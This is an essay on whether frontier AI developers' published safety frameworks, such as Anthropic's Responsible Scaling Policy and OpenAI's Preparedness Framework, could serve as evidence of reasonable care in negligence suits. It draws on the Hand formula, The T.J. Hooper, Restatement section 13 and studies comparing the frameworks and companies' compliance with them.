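# Frontier safety frameworks as the standard of care in AI negligence suits

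## Negligence law and published AI safety frameworks

Negligence is a civil claim that the defendant harmed the plaintiff by failing to take reasonable care. It covers most accidents in American law, from car crashes to surgical errors, and people who blame an AI system for an injury have begun to sue its developer for negligence. A court hearing one of these suits has to decide how careful the developer ought to have been, with few earlier decisions about AI to go on. Since 2023, the largest developers have been publishing frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In these documents, developers of the most capable models say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. Some legal scholars propose that courts use the frameworks, together with the practices the labs share, as the benchmark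 for reasonable care.

### The elements of a negligence claim

A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. Negligence is mostly judge-made state law, so the wording of these elements varies by state, but *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) finds that undue carelessness is the core of negligence in every state.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Courts now define the duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and in most cases nobody contests it, but some of the exceptions matter for AI. People usually have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless, for instance, they themselves actively increased the danger. Much of the harm that AI developers worry about would come from third parties misusing a model. Courts also recognize a duty to avoid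 purely economic or purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against anyone.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care the law required of the defendant in the circumstances. Ordinarily that is the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken, and a jury decides whether the defendant met it. The test is objective. Choi writes that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a technique its peers commonly use, but that the law does not expect it to adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice.

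Juries normally decide causation and damage as well, although a judge can end a case early if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two was not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer might reply that the missing safeguard would have made no difference, or that a malicious user hijacked the model. Courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, and Choi thinks a developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the unpredictable model itself broke the chain of causation. Damage means an actual injury, typically to someone's body or property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. Similarly, a lab that skips one of its own safety tests owes no damages in negligence if no harm follows.

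Safety frameworks matter mainly in deciding whether a developer breached its duty of care. Jurors can't judge from everyday experience how a frontier model should be tested, as they can with careful driving. Fathom, an AI governance advocacy group, sympathizes with jurors who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was still new. Plaintiffs also face what Ramakrishnan calls the proof-of-breach problem: they must produce evidence of carelessness to get to a jury, and the cost of finding it lowers the settlement they can expect. They can read a published framework before filing suit. The framework may also bear on whether the developer owed a duty, because under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who takes on a protective task may owe a duty to perform it carefully.

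Strict liability and products liability depend less on the defendant's conduct than negligence does. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Under products liability, the plaintiff has to show that a product was defective, though courts now judge most defects by a standard close to reasonableness. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is currently the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, since no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

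### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define breach precisely comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. On January 4, 1944, two men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the lines of six barges moored in New York Harbor. Minutes later the barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had left the previous afternoon.

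Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees, found no general rule in them, and explained why there could be none. How much care an owner owes depends on three quantities that change with the place and the weather:

- *P*, the probability that the barge will break away (in general terms, that the harm will happen if the defendant omits the precaution);
- *L*, the gravity of the injury if she does;
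- *B*, the burden of adequate precautions.

Omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million (*B*) and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance (*P*) of $5 billion in damage (*L*). *P* × *L* is $5 million, so omitting the safeguard is negligent. If the chance is one in ten thousand, *P* × *L* falls to $500,000 and omitting it is reasonable. Few safeguards remove a risk altogether, so in practice *P* has to be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of harm.

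Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that it was fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight because the harbor was crowded with war traffic, the January days were short, and hurried crews were likely to make mistakes with the lines. The owner's recovery also depended on causation. The owner recovered in full for the collision because the barges would have broken loose even with a bargee on board. But a bargee would have called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

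For AI, the main difficulty is estimating *P*. In the example above, a tenfold disagreement about the probability reverses the verdict, and experts on catastrophic misuse can easily disagree by more than that. The burden is also open to dispute, because a safeguard that makes a model less useful takes benefits away from the public as well as the developer. Ramakrishnan considers it an advantage of negligence that it can account for these public benefits, which stricter forms of liability may suppress.

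A court can avoid the arithmetic by asking what others in the trade do. Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and added that if the custom of the harbor did not require it, "the situation is one where custom should control." Yet in an 1843 case that Hand cited, the court held a schooner liable for leaving nobody on board, even though that was the custom of the port.

### What a framework contains

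METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of the labs' frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, identified nine elements that recur across the frameworks of twelve companies. The table shows how many companies' frameworks had each element in the report's March and December 2025 editions.

| Element | What the developer sets out | March 2025 | December 2025 |
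|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of a dangerous ability at which new safeguards become necessary | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on who can use the model and on what it will do | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 8 | 9 |
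| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, is a current example. It has four capability thresholds. One covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, and another covers systems that could replace a small number of world-leading specialists in designing new ones. The other two cover AI systems in a position to sabotage high-stakes work and AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research, especially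 research on AI.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the first kind of weapons risk, it plans to maintain its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, a bug bounty program and security controls against theft. Its recommendation for the industry is more abstract. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it, and it writes of the industry-wide recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

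Evaluations feed into Risk Reports, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. Each report sets out evidence about the models' capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

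The conditions for stopping have changed most. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay only for models that cross the automated-research threshold, and only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Elsewhere it says it "would strongly consider" a pause. METR based its December 2025 count on version 2.2, so the figure of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes a commitment that Anthropic has since narrowed.

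OpenAI applied its framework in the summer of 2026. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, and a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

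### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by March 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and the count was still twelve that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI.

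Since then, existing frameworks have changed faster than new ones have appeared. By July 2026, five leading developers had published new or fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described them as having "weak teeth". Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its framework during the Astra episode. Since a jury judges conduct by the circumstances at the time, a litigant who relies on a framework will have to establish which version was in force when the developer acted.

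### The argument in four premises

The case for using these documents in negligence suits rests on four premises:

1. Courts look to industry custom, the precautions that most firms in a trade actually follow, when they decide what reasonable care required.
2. The published frameworks express a custom among frontier developers.
3. A lab's own framework is evidence about that lab, in particular about the risks it foresaw and the precautions it thought practicable.
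4. Statutes can raise or lower the weight of both the custom and the lab's own framework.

Hand had already written the leading opinion on custom, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1932, and few lawyers would dispute that custom is relevant. It is harder to show that the frameworks reflect a custom, because custom consists of what companies do, and twelve documents stating similar intentions do not prove twelve similar practices. Using a lab's own framework avoids that difficulty, because a firm's rule for itself can be informative about that firm even if no competitor has a similar one. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and foreign AI rules up to June 2026, found that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

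The strong claim about safety frameworks is that they set the standard of care, so a lab that kept to them was careful enough and a lab that fell short of them was not. The weak claim is that they are evidence of the standard, and a jury may weigh them along with expert testimony and the costs and risks in Hand's formula. The difference matters if a lab ran every test in its framework and then released a model that helped a user injure someone, when a cheap extra safeguard would have prevented the injury. The lab would win on breach under the strong claim, but under the weak claim it could point to its compliance and still lose.

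Choi says that under the ordinary rule, meeting industry standards is not enough if the whole industry lags behind acceptable levels of precaution, which favors the weak claim. Doctors and lawyers are an exception because courts base their standard of care on customary practice, and Choi thinks this approach is arguably a better fit for AI. The strong claim therefore succeeds only if judges extend to AI developers the deference they now give mainly to professionals, or if a legislature tells them to. The weak claim requires only that a judge find the framework relevant and let the jury see it.

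## How courts use industry custom to judge reasonable care

### The T.J. Hooper

The leading American case on custom, *The T.J. Hooper*, arose from the loss of two coal barges. On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges loaded with coal. The weather was still fair when they passed the harbor of refuge at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8. The next day they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges, the *Northern 17* and the *Northern 30*, leaked badly and sank on March 10.

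Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon with loaded barges, and all four took shelter at the breakwater. A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and three of the four masters testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the masters and did not work properly. No statute required such tugs to carry a radio.

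In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, relied on custom to decide whether the tugs' owner had a duty to equip them with working radios. The negligence charge failed without that duty, because Coxe found that none of the three masters would have stopped without the radio reports. One captain had testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had working radios. Coxe concluded that using radio was an almost universal practice and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply effective sets.

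The tug owner appealed and lost again, for a different reason. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, thought it unfair to say that coastwise carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. Only one line did so, and the others relied on their crews. The two judges disagreed partly because Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who supplied one.

Hand reasoned instead from costs and benefits, much as he would in the Hand formula fifteen years later. An adequate radio set was cheap and reasonably reliable. A tug might have half a mile of heavy barges behind it, and the set could warn its master of dangers he could not otherwise discover. Although the trade had not yet generally adopted the sets, Hand did not accept this as a complete answer. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"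 in taking up new devices. An industry's habits may be persuasive, but "courts must in the end say what is required."

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not. In that situation, he wrote, a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". He did not need the remark about a lagging trade to decide the case. Lawyers nonetheless often remember it as one in which a court overrode an industry's custom. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes it that way and states that the custom was to go without radios.

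The decision therefore supports the fairly narrow point that when practice in a trade is divided, a defendant cannot escape liability just by showing that a precaution is not yet in general use. Hand can't have meant that whatever one firm adopts binds all the others, since he also relied on the low cost of the radios and on the conduct of the masters who had heard the forecasts. Both judges also described the tugs' fault as unseaworthiness, the admiralty concept of whether a vessel is fit for its voyage. The case may still help someone suing an AI lab that left out a cheap safeguard some of its competitors had adopted, but it offers little support to a lab arguing that compliance with custom should settle the matter.

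### Custom as evidence

Later courts adopted Hand's remark as a rule anyway. Go Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper*, an online index of decisions that cite the case, counts citations from 89 courts. In one of those decisions, from 2002, the Ninth Circuit cited Hand in stating that custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. A federal court in Wisconsin likewise wrote in 2023 that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability."

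The usual modern statement of the rule is section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. They are influential but do not bind state courts. Section 13 has two sides:

- Complying with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence.
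- Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence that the defendant was negligent, but a jury does not have to find negligence.

The words about increased risk protect a firm that replaces the usual precaution with a better one. *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an open casebook on H2O, quotes the Restatement's comment that following custom "confirms that the actor has behaved in an ordinary way." A plaintiff can still argue that the ordinary way was careless.

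Departures from custom tend to be more informative than conformity. If most firms in a trade take a precaution, it is probably affordable, and a competent firm would probably have noticed the risk. New York's highest court considered a departure in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), after a glass shower door shattered and injured a tenant. Safety glass was by then widely used in such doors, but this one was made of ordinary glass, which looked the same. According to the opinion, extracted in Lumen Learning's *Use of Custom*, proof that a defendant followed an accepted practice "may establish due care", and proof that the defendant ignored one may establish liability if the departure was a proximate cause of the accident.

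An industry custom deserves more trust when customers understand the danger, because they can refuse to buy from careless firms, and over time that should push common practice toward reasonable practice. That pressure is much weaker if only the firms understand the risk, or if the people at risk aren't customers. Both conditions may hold for frontier AI, where a malicious user could injure people who have never dealt with the developer. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is persuasive largely because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience, and a new industry has had little time to gain that experience.

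Section 13 therefore supports the weak claim about safety frameworks and contradicts the strong one, even if the frameworks do express a custom.

### Written standards in 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts treat standards in practice. They define a standard broadly, as an agreed way of doing something, so the term covers regulations, the technical documents of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), firms' internal policies, and custom. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", then read the results and kept the decisions that discussed in substance how a standard bore on the outcome. That left 107 reported cases, many about machinery, vehicles and consumer goods.

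They conclude that compliance is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. They do not say how many of the 107 cases came out each way, and they warn that the collection is neither comprehensive nor large enough for econometric analysis. The collection also consists of judges' written opinions, many of them rulings on which evidence or experts a jury may hear. Jurors might give a defendant's compliance much more weight than those rulings suggest, and a search of written opinions would not detect it.

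The article also needs some care because ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts that report the survey and apply it to AI. It worked from outlines, case summaries and memos, and people then revised the draft. In one prompt, ChatGPT was told that it had produced at least one incorrect citation and was asked to find an example. The published article still has mistakes. It attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand, though the phrase does not appear in his opinion, and it cites a Mississippi Court of Appeals decision as one from the state's Supreme Court. The article's general conclusion agrees with section 13 and the appellate decisions above, so it is more reliable than the descriptions of individual cases.

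Courts in the sample let parties use standards for several purposes, of which four matter most for AI:

- **Breach.** A standard can serve as a benchmark for what a careful firm does. In a 2022 case in Georgia, as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, a federal court allowed jurors to consider ISO standards as one factor but would not instruct them that a violation was automatically a breach.
- **Feasibility.** A standard can show that a precaution was technically and economically possible.
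- **Notice.** A standard can show what an industry knew about a danger at a particular date.
- **Expert method.** Judges screen expert testimony for reliability, and an expert who applies a recognized standard to the facts is more likely to pass. One who merely lists standards may not.

Hurwitz and Lu expect the main disputes over AI standards to be about experts and evidence, at least early on. An expert will have to explain to the jury what competent development looks like, and can cite a published standard in support. The other side can reply that the standard was written for someone else. Courts have sometimes excluded workplace safety rules from suits against manufacturers because the rules govern employers. A document written for a model's developer may likewise offer little guidance on the duties of a company that builds a product on that model.

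The role of industry custom also depends on the type of claim. According to Hurwitz and Lu, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a manufacturer facing a strict-liability claim over a product's design cannot use compliance with industry standards to show that the design was safe. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. In a negligence case, the jury has to judge that conduct, so the same evidence is normally relevant.

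### Standards that come too late

AI companies revise their safety documents often, so many suits will involve a standard that appeared after the defendant acted. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts are wary of using a later standard to prove what an industry knew earlier, but more willing to accept it as proof of what was feasible. Their finding is based mainly on two products liability cases.

*Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc* (Irving, 2002), a Mississippi Court of Appeals decision, concerned a 1993 paint store fire in which a circuit breaker manufactured in 1974 had failed to trip. Mississippi's statute required the plaintiffs to show that the manufacturer knew of the defect or should have known of it from the knowledge reasonably available. Their expert, an electrical engineer, reasoned backward from a 1980 industry standard. He said that work on it must have ended by about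 mid-1978 and that standards ran on a five-year cycle, so the industry probably knew in 1973 that breakers could bind. The court replied that knowing the revision cycle is different from knowing the standards.

The plaintiffs also had a 1975 version, but the trial judge excluded it because they did not produce it until noon on the last day of trial. The appeal court agreed and added that the document would not have been enough anyway, because publication in 1975 did not necessarily mean that the whole industry had the knowledge before then. This passage was a closing observation in a case the plaintiffs had already lost on other grounds, although Hurwitz and Lu call it a holding.

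In *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (Bye, 2008), the Eighth Circuit allowed expert testimony that relied partly on a standard published after the product was built. A carpenter died in Kansas City when the rear wheels of his scissor lift dropped into a hole in a concrete floor and the lift tipped over. The manufacturer had built the lift in 1995 without "pothole protection", a set of bars that drop down to steady it. The family's engineering expert argued that the stability tests in a 1999 standard effectively required the bars. He also relied on other manufacturers' use of such protection, in one case as early as 1987, and on the defendant's own memoranda, which discussed the need for it in January 1995. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts and ended the case, but the Eighth Circuit reversed both rulings.

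A later standard probably helps a negligence plaintiff less than it helped the Sappingtons. They sued in strict liability under Missouri law, where the question was whether the lift was unreasonably dangerous. A negligence plaintiff also has to show that a reasonable developer would have recognized the risk when it acted. Suppose a lab releases a model in March, someone misuses it in June, and the leading labs agree on a new safeguard in September. The September agreement may help prove that the safeguard was possible in March. To prove that the lab should have known the safeguard was needed, the plaintiff would want earlier evidence, such as published research, incident reports or a competitor that already used it.

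The same problem affects defendants. Hurwitz and Lu note that standards have usually followed years of accidents and engineering experience, whereas governments and companies are writing AI standards before much of that experience exists. They expect courts to be cautious about letting such early documents define reasonable care. But they admit that judges may be tempted to accept a widely recognized framework as good enough, because the alternative is to give jurors a technical question with no obvious limits.

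### Whether AI developers are professionals

Medicine is the main exception to the rule in section 13. A doctor who follows the accepted practice of the profession has traditionally met the standard of care, even if a jury would have preferred more caution. Peters (2024) quotes a 1937 Missouri court that objected to juries being "turned loose" to condemn a treatment that the most skillful surgeons uniformly used. In 2012, a Connecticut court still defined the required care as that "customarily demonstrated by physicians in the same line of practice." Expert witnesses normally tell jurors what the custom is. If the profession is divided, a doctor can meet the standard by following a respectable minority.

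This deference has never been complete, and it may be shrinking. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute finalized a restatement of medical malpractice law that bases the standard of care on what a reasonable physician would do, with custom informing but not determining the answer. If state courts follow the restatement, they will judge doctors much more like other negligence defendants.

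Choi nevertheless sees a case for extending the professional standard to AI. Methods change quickly and vary between companies and applications, so a court that defined one reasonable way to build a model might suppress approaches that later prove better. A customary standard would let several schools of practice coexist. It would also have AI experts testify about what their field does, which might make the industry's practices more transparent. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

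Professional status could also hurt developers. Choi notes that the usual bar on claims for purely economic loss does not apply to professional malpractice. A developer judged by its peers' customs might therefore face suits over purely financial losses that ordinary negligence law would not allow.

A more basic objection is that AI developers may not have settled customs for a court to defer to. Choi acknowledges that software engineers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable development, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. According to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, choosing metrics and thresholds is a matter of "human judgment", and experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure risk. But Choi also points out that commercial developers use fairly similar techniques and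 that the field is small and hard to enter, so common methods may emerge.

The professional standard is designed to tolerate disagreement, so disagreement alone does not defeat Choi's proposal. But in a field without established schools of practice, where each company is still improvising, almost any developer could call its own habits a school, and the standard would rule out very little.

Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to AI developers as they do to doctors, because AI engineering is not a regulated profession. A state can discipline a doctor or revoke a doctor's license, so a malpractice suit is only one of the checks on bad practice. AI engineers need no license and have no professional body with comparable powers. The closest comparison may be the medical device representatives who advise surgeons during operations. They often know more about the device than the surgeon,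 but they are not members of the medical profession, and it is unclear which standard should apply to them. Hurwitz and Lu found no strong parallel to medical deference in their survey and think the lack of a regulated profession may make courts more inclined to suspect that a young industry is lagging.

A court that accepted Choi's analogy would still need evidence that developers follow their safety frameworks before deferring to those frameworks, because the professional standard is based on what practitioners actually do.

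## Whether AI labs' frameworks amount to an industry custom

### The RAND argument

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, discusses how shared safety practices could affect the liability of AI developers. According to its summary, reprinted in the law blog post *AI Liability* (2024), if "most or many" firms in an industry take a precaution, courts under existing doctrine will typically see that as strong evidence that leaving it out is negligent. A developer that skips a common precaution is therefore more likely to lose, unless it does something comparably rigorous instead. The primer's examples include testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft.

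The authors also suggest that safety-conscious developers and industry bodies use this rule deliberately by publicizing their procedures, which can help set "customs" that courts may consider when they judge other developers. This cautious wording fits the weak claim that frameworks are evidence a jury may weigh. A careful lab could thus raise a careless competitor's legal risk without new legislation. Publicity does not create a custom until competitors adopt the practice, although it may help a plaintiff prove that those competitors knew about a danger. The phrase "most or many" is generous to plaintiffs, because if many firms take a precaution and many others don't, the trade is divided, as the tug owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*.

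Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as "strongly probative of negligence". A best practice need not be common, so this would let a plaintiff rely on what only the most careful labs do. But they describe best practices for AI safety as still emerging, and they think tort law should play a smaller role than regulation. They also warn that industry standards and expert testimony may be less reliable in this field, because many of its leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the labs. Those ties would also make a custom harder to prove, since the people who know best what frontier labs do tend to work at the labs or with people who do.

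A stronger version of the argument holds that voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already have legal force, because courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. If so, a plaintiff could rely on a standard that few firms follow. But under the same test, a court could also find a widely followed standard inadequate, so this version does not help a lab that wants compliance to settle whether it was negligent.

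### What the frameworks share

RAND's argument holds only if most developers take some of the same precautions. Each of the nine elements METR identified appears in most of the twelve published frameworks, and the frameworks also focus on similar dangers. As METR's March 2025 edition describes them, eleven of the twelve covered chemical or biological weapons. The exception was Cohere's, which focuses on risks to its business customers.

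Many suits against AI developers concern dangers other than those in the frameworks. Several that Ramakrishnan cites allege that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide or reinforced a user's delusions. METR's summary of the threats in each framework does not mention suicide or self-harm. Even a well-established custom of testing whether models could help someone make bioweapons would be of little use to a jury in these cases.

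How common a precaution is also depends on which companies count as part of the industry. In December 2025, eight companies had frameworks with conditions for halting development. They were a majority of the twelve companies with frameworks but a minority of the twenty that had promised one. With so few companies, one or two policy changes can create or end a majority. The companies' choices are also not fully independent, because later companies could copy earlier frameworks. Agreement among a dozen companies working from the same template is weaker evidence that a precaution is sensible than agreement among hundreds that learned separately from accidents.

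METR recorded whether each framework addressed a subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the same twelve companies had committed to, scoring their frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion and marked it down for discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" in place of "we will". The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic's version 2.2 scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's framework scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent.

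The low median is compatible with a custom, because the researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and a trade can have a uniform practice that falls well short of nuclear safety. The scores on individual criteria are more informative. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 percent for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, so having some such procedure may be close to customary. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk. METR credited nine frameworks with setting out when and how often the company would run evaluations, yet seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on specifying how often, so several companies had evidently addressed the subject without committing to much.

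The 54 percent figure is better evidence of feasibility than of custom. If one company has promised a precaution in writing, its competitors will find it harder to call that precaution impossible. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best provisions together would earn 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk committees and audits from older industries, whereas good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. They also caution that one company's practice may not work for another. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent, so that ranking warrants some caution.

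Vague terms are a bigger obstacle to proving a custom than low scores are. Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most use phrases such as "as appropriate" when discussing pausing development. A jury can tell whether a tug had a working radio, but it would struggle to decide whether a lab had departed from a practice of considering a pause when appropriate.

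### Promises and practice

Even precise, identical frameworks would not prove a custom unless the companies followed them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's properties and test results.

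The best evidence on compliance concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments, which the White House drew up and sixteen companies accepted between July 2023 and July 2024. They covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous behavior and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence the companies had disclosed publicly by the end of 2024. On average, the companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Two researchers separately scored every company and initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were vague.

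A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke the promise, since the companies had mostly not agreed to publish such evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The abstract gives the average score for this commitment as 17 percent and the results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores are consistent with 17 percent.

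Weight security is also one of the most common promises in the frameworks. Timing explains part of the contrast with the scores. Meta and Cohere, for instance, scored zero, but they published their frameworks in February 2025, after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence. Companies also have good reasons not to reveal how they guard their weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether strong protection is nearly universal or fairly rare.

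Eight companies appear in both studies. The table compares the strength of their frameworks with the share of White House indicators they satisfied.

| Company | Framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind's framework) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
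| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

Companies with stronger frameworks tended to do better on the White House commitments. This is mild evidence that the frameworks reflect real effort, but it may only show that some companies publish more than others, because both studies relied on public documents. A plaintiff may be able to get better evidence than the researchers had, because a court can order a defendant to hand over its test records. To prove a custom, though, the plaintiff would need similar evidence about several of the defendant's competitors, who would likely resist providing it.

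### Whether a custom can sink

Some companies have weakened their commitments since publishing them. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version dropped both that commitment and the draft's capability thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped a numerical example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold. It also newly allowed the company to justify a release on the grounds that the release added little risk compared with competitors' models.

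Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3 of its policy, released in February 2026. In an updated version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had not clearly justified their own changes. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's summer index, which Axios covered in July in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. Those grades are also based largely on public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

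METR's counts gave no sign of this, because a framework can still cover a subject after its wording has become weaker.

Competition makes further weakening likely. As Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't. Some frameworks add to the pressure by measuring risk against what competitors have released. Meta's threshold, for example, applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from another company could keep Meta's below the threshold. A company that lowers its standards therefore gives the others a reason to do the same.

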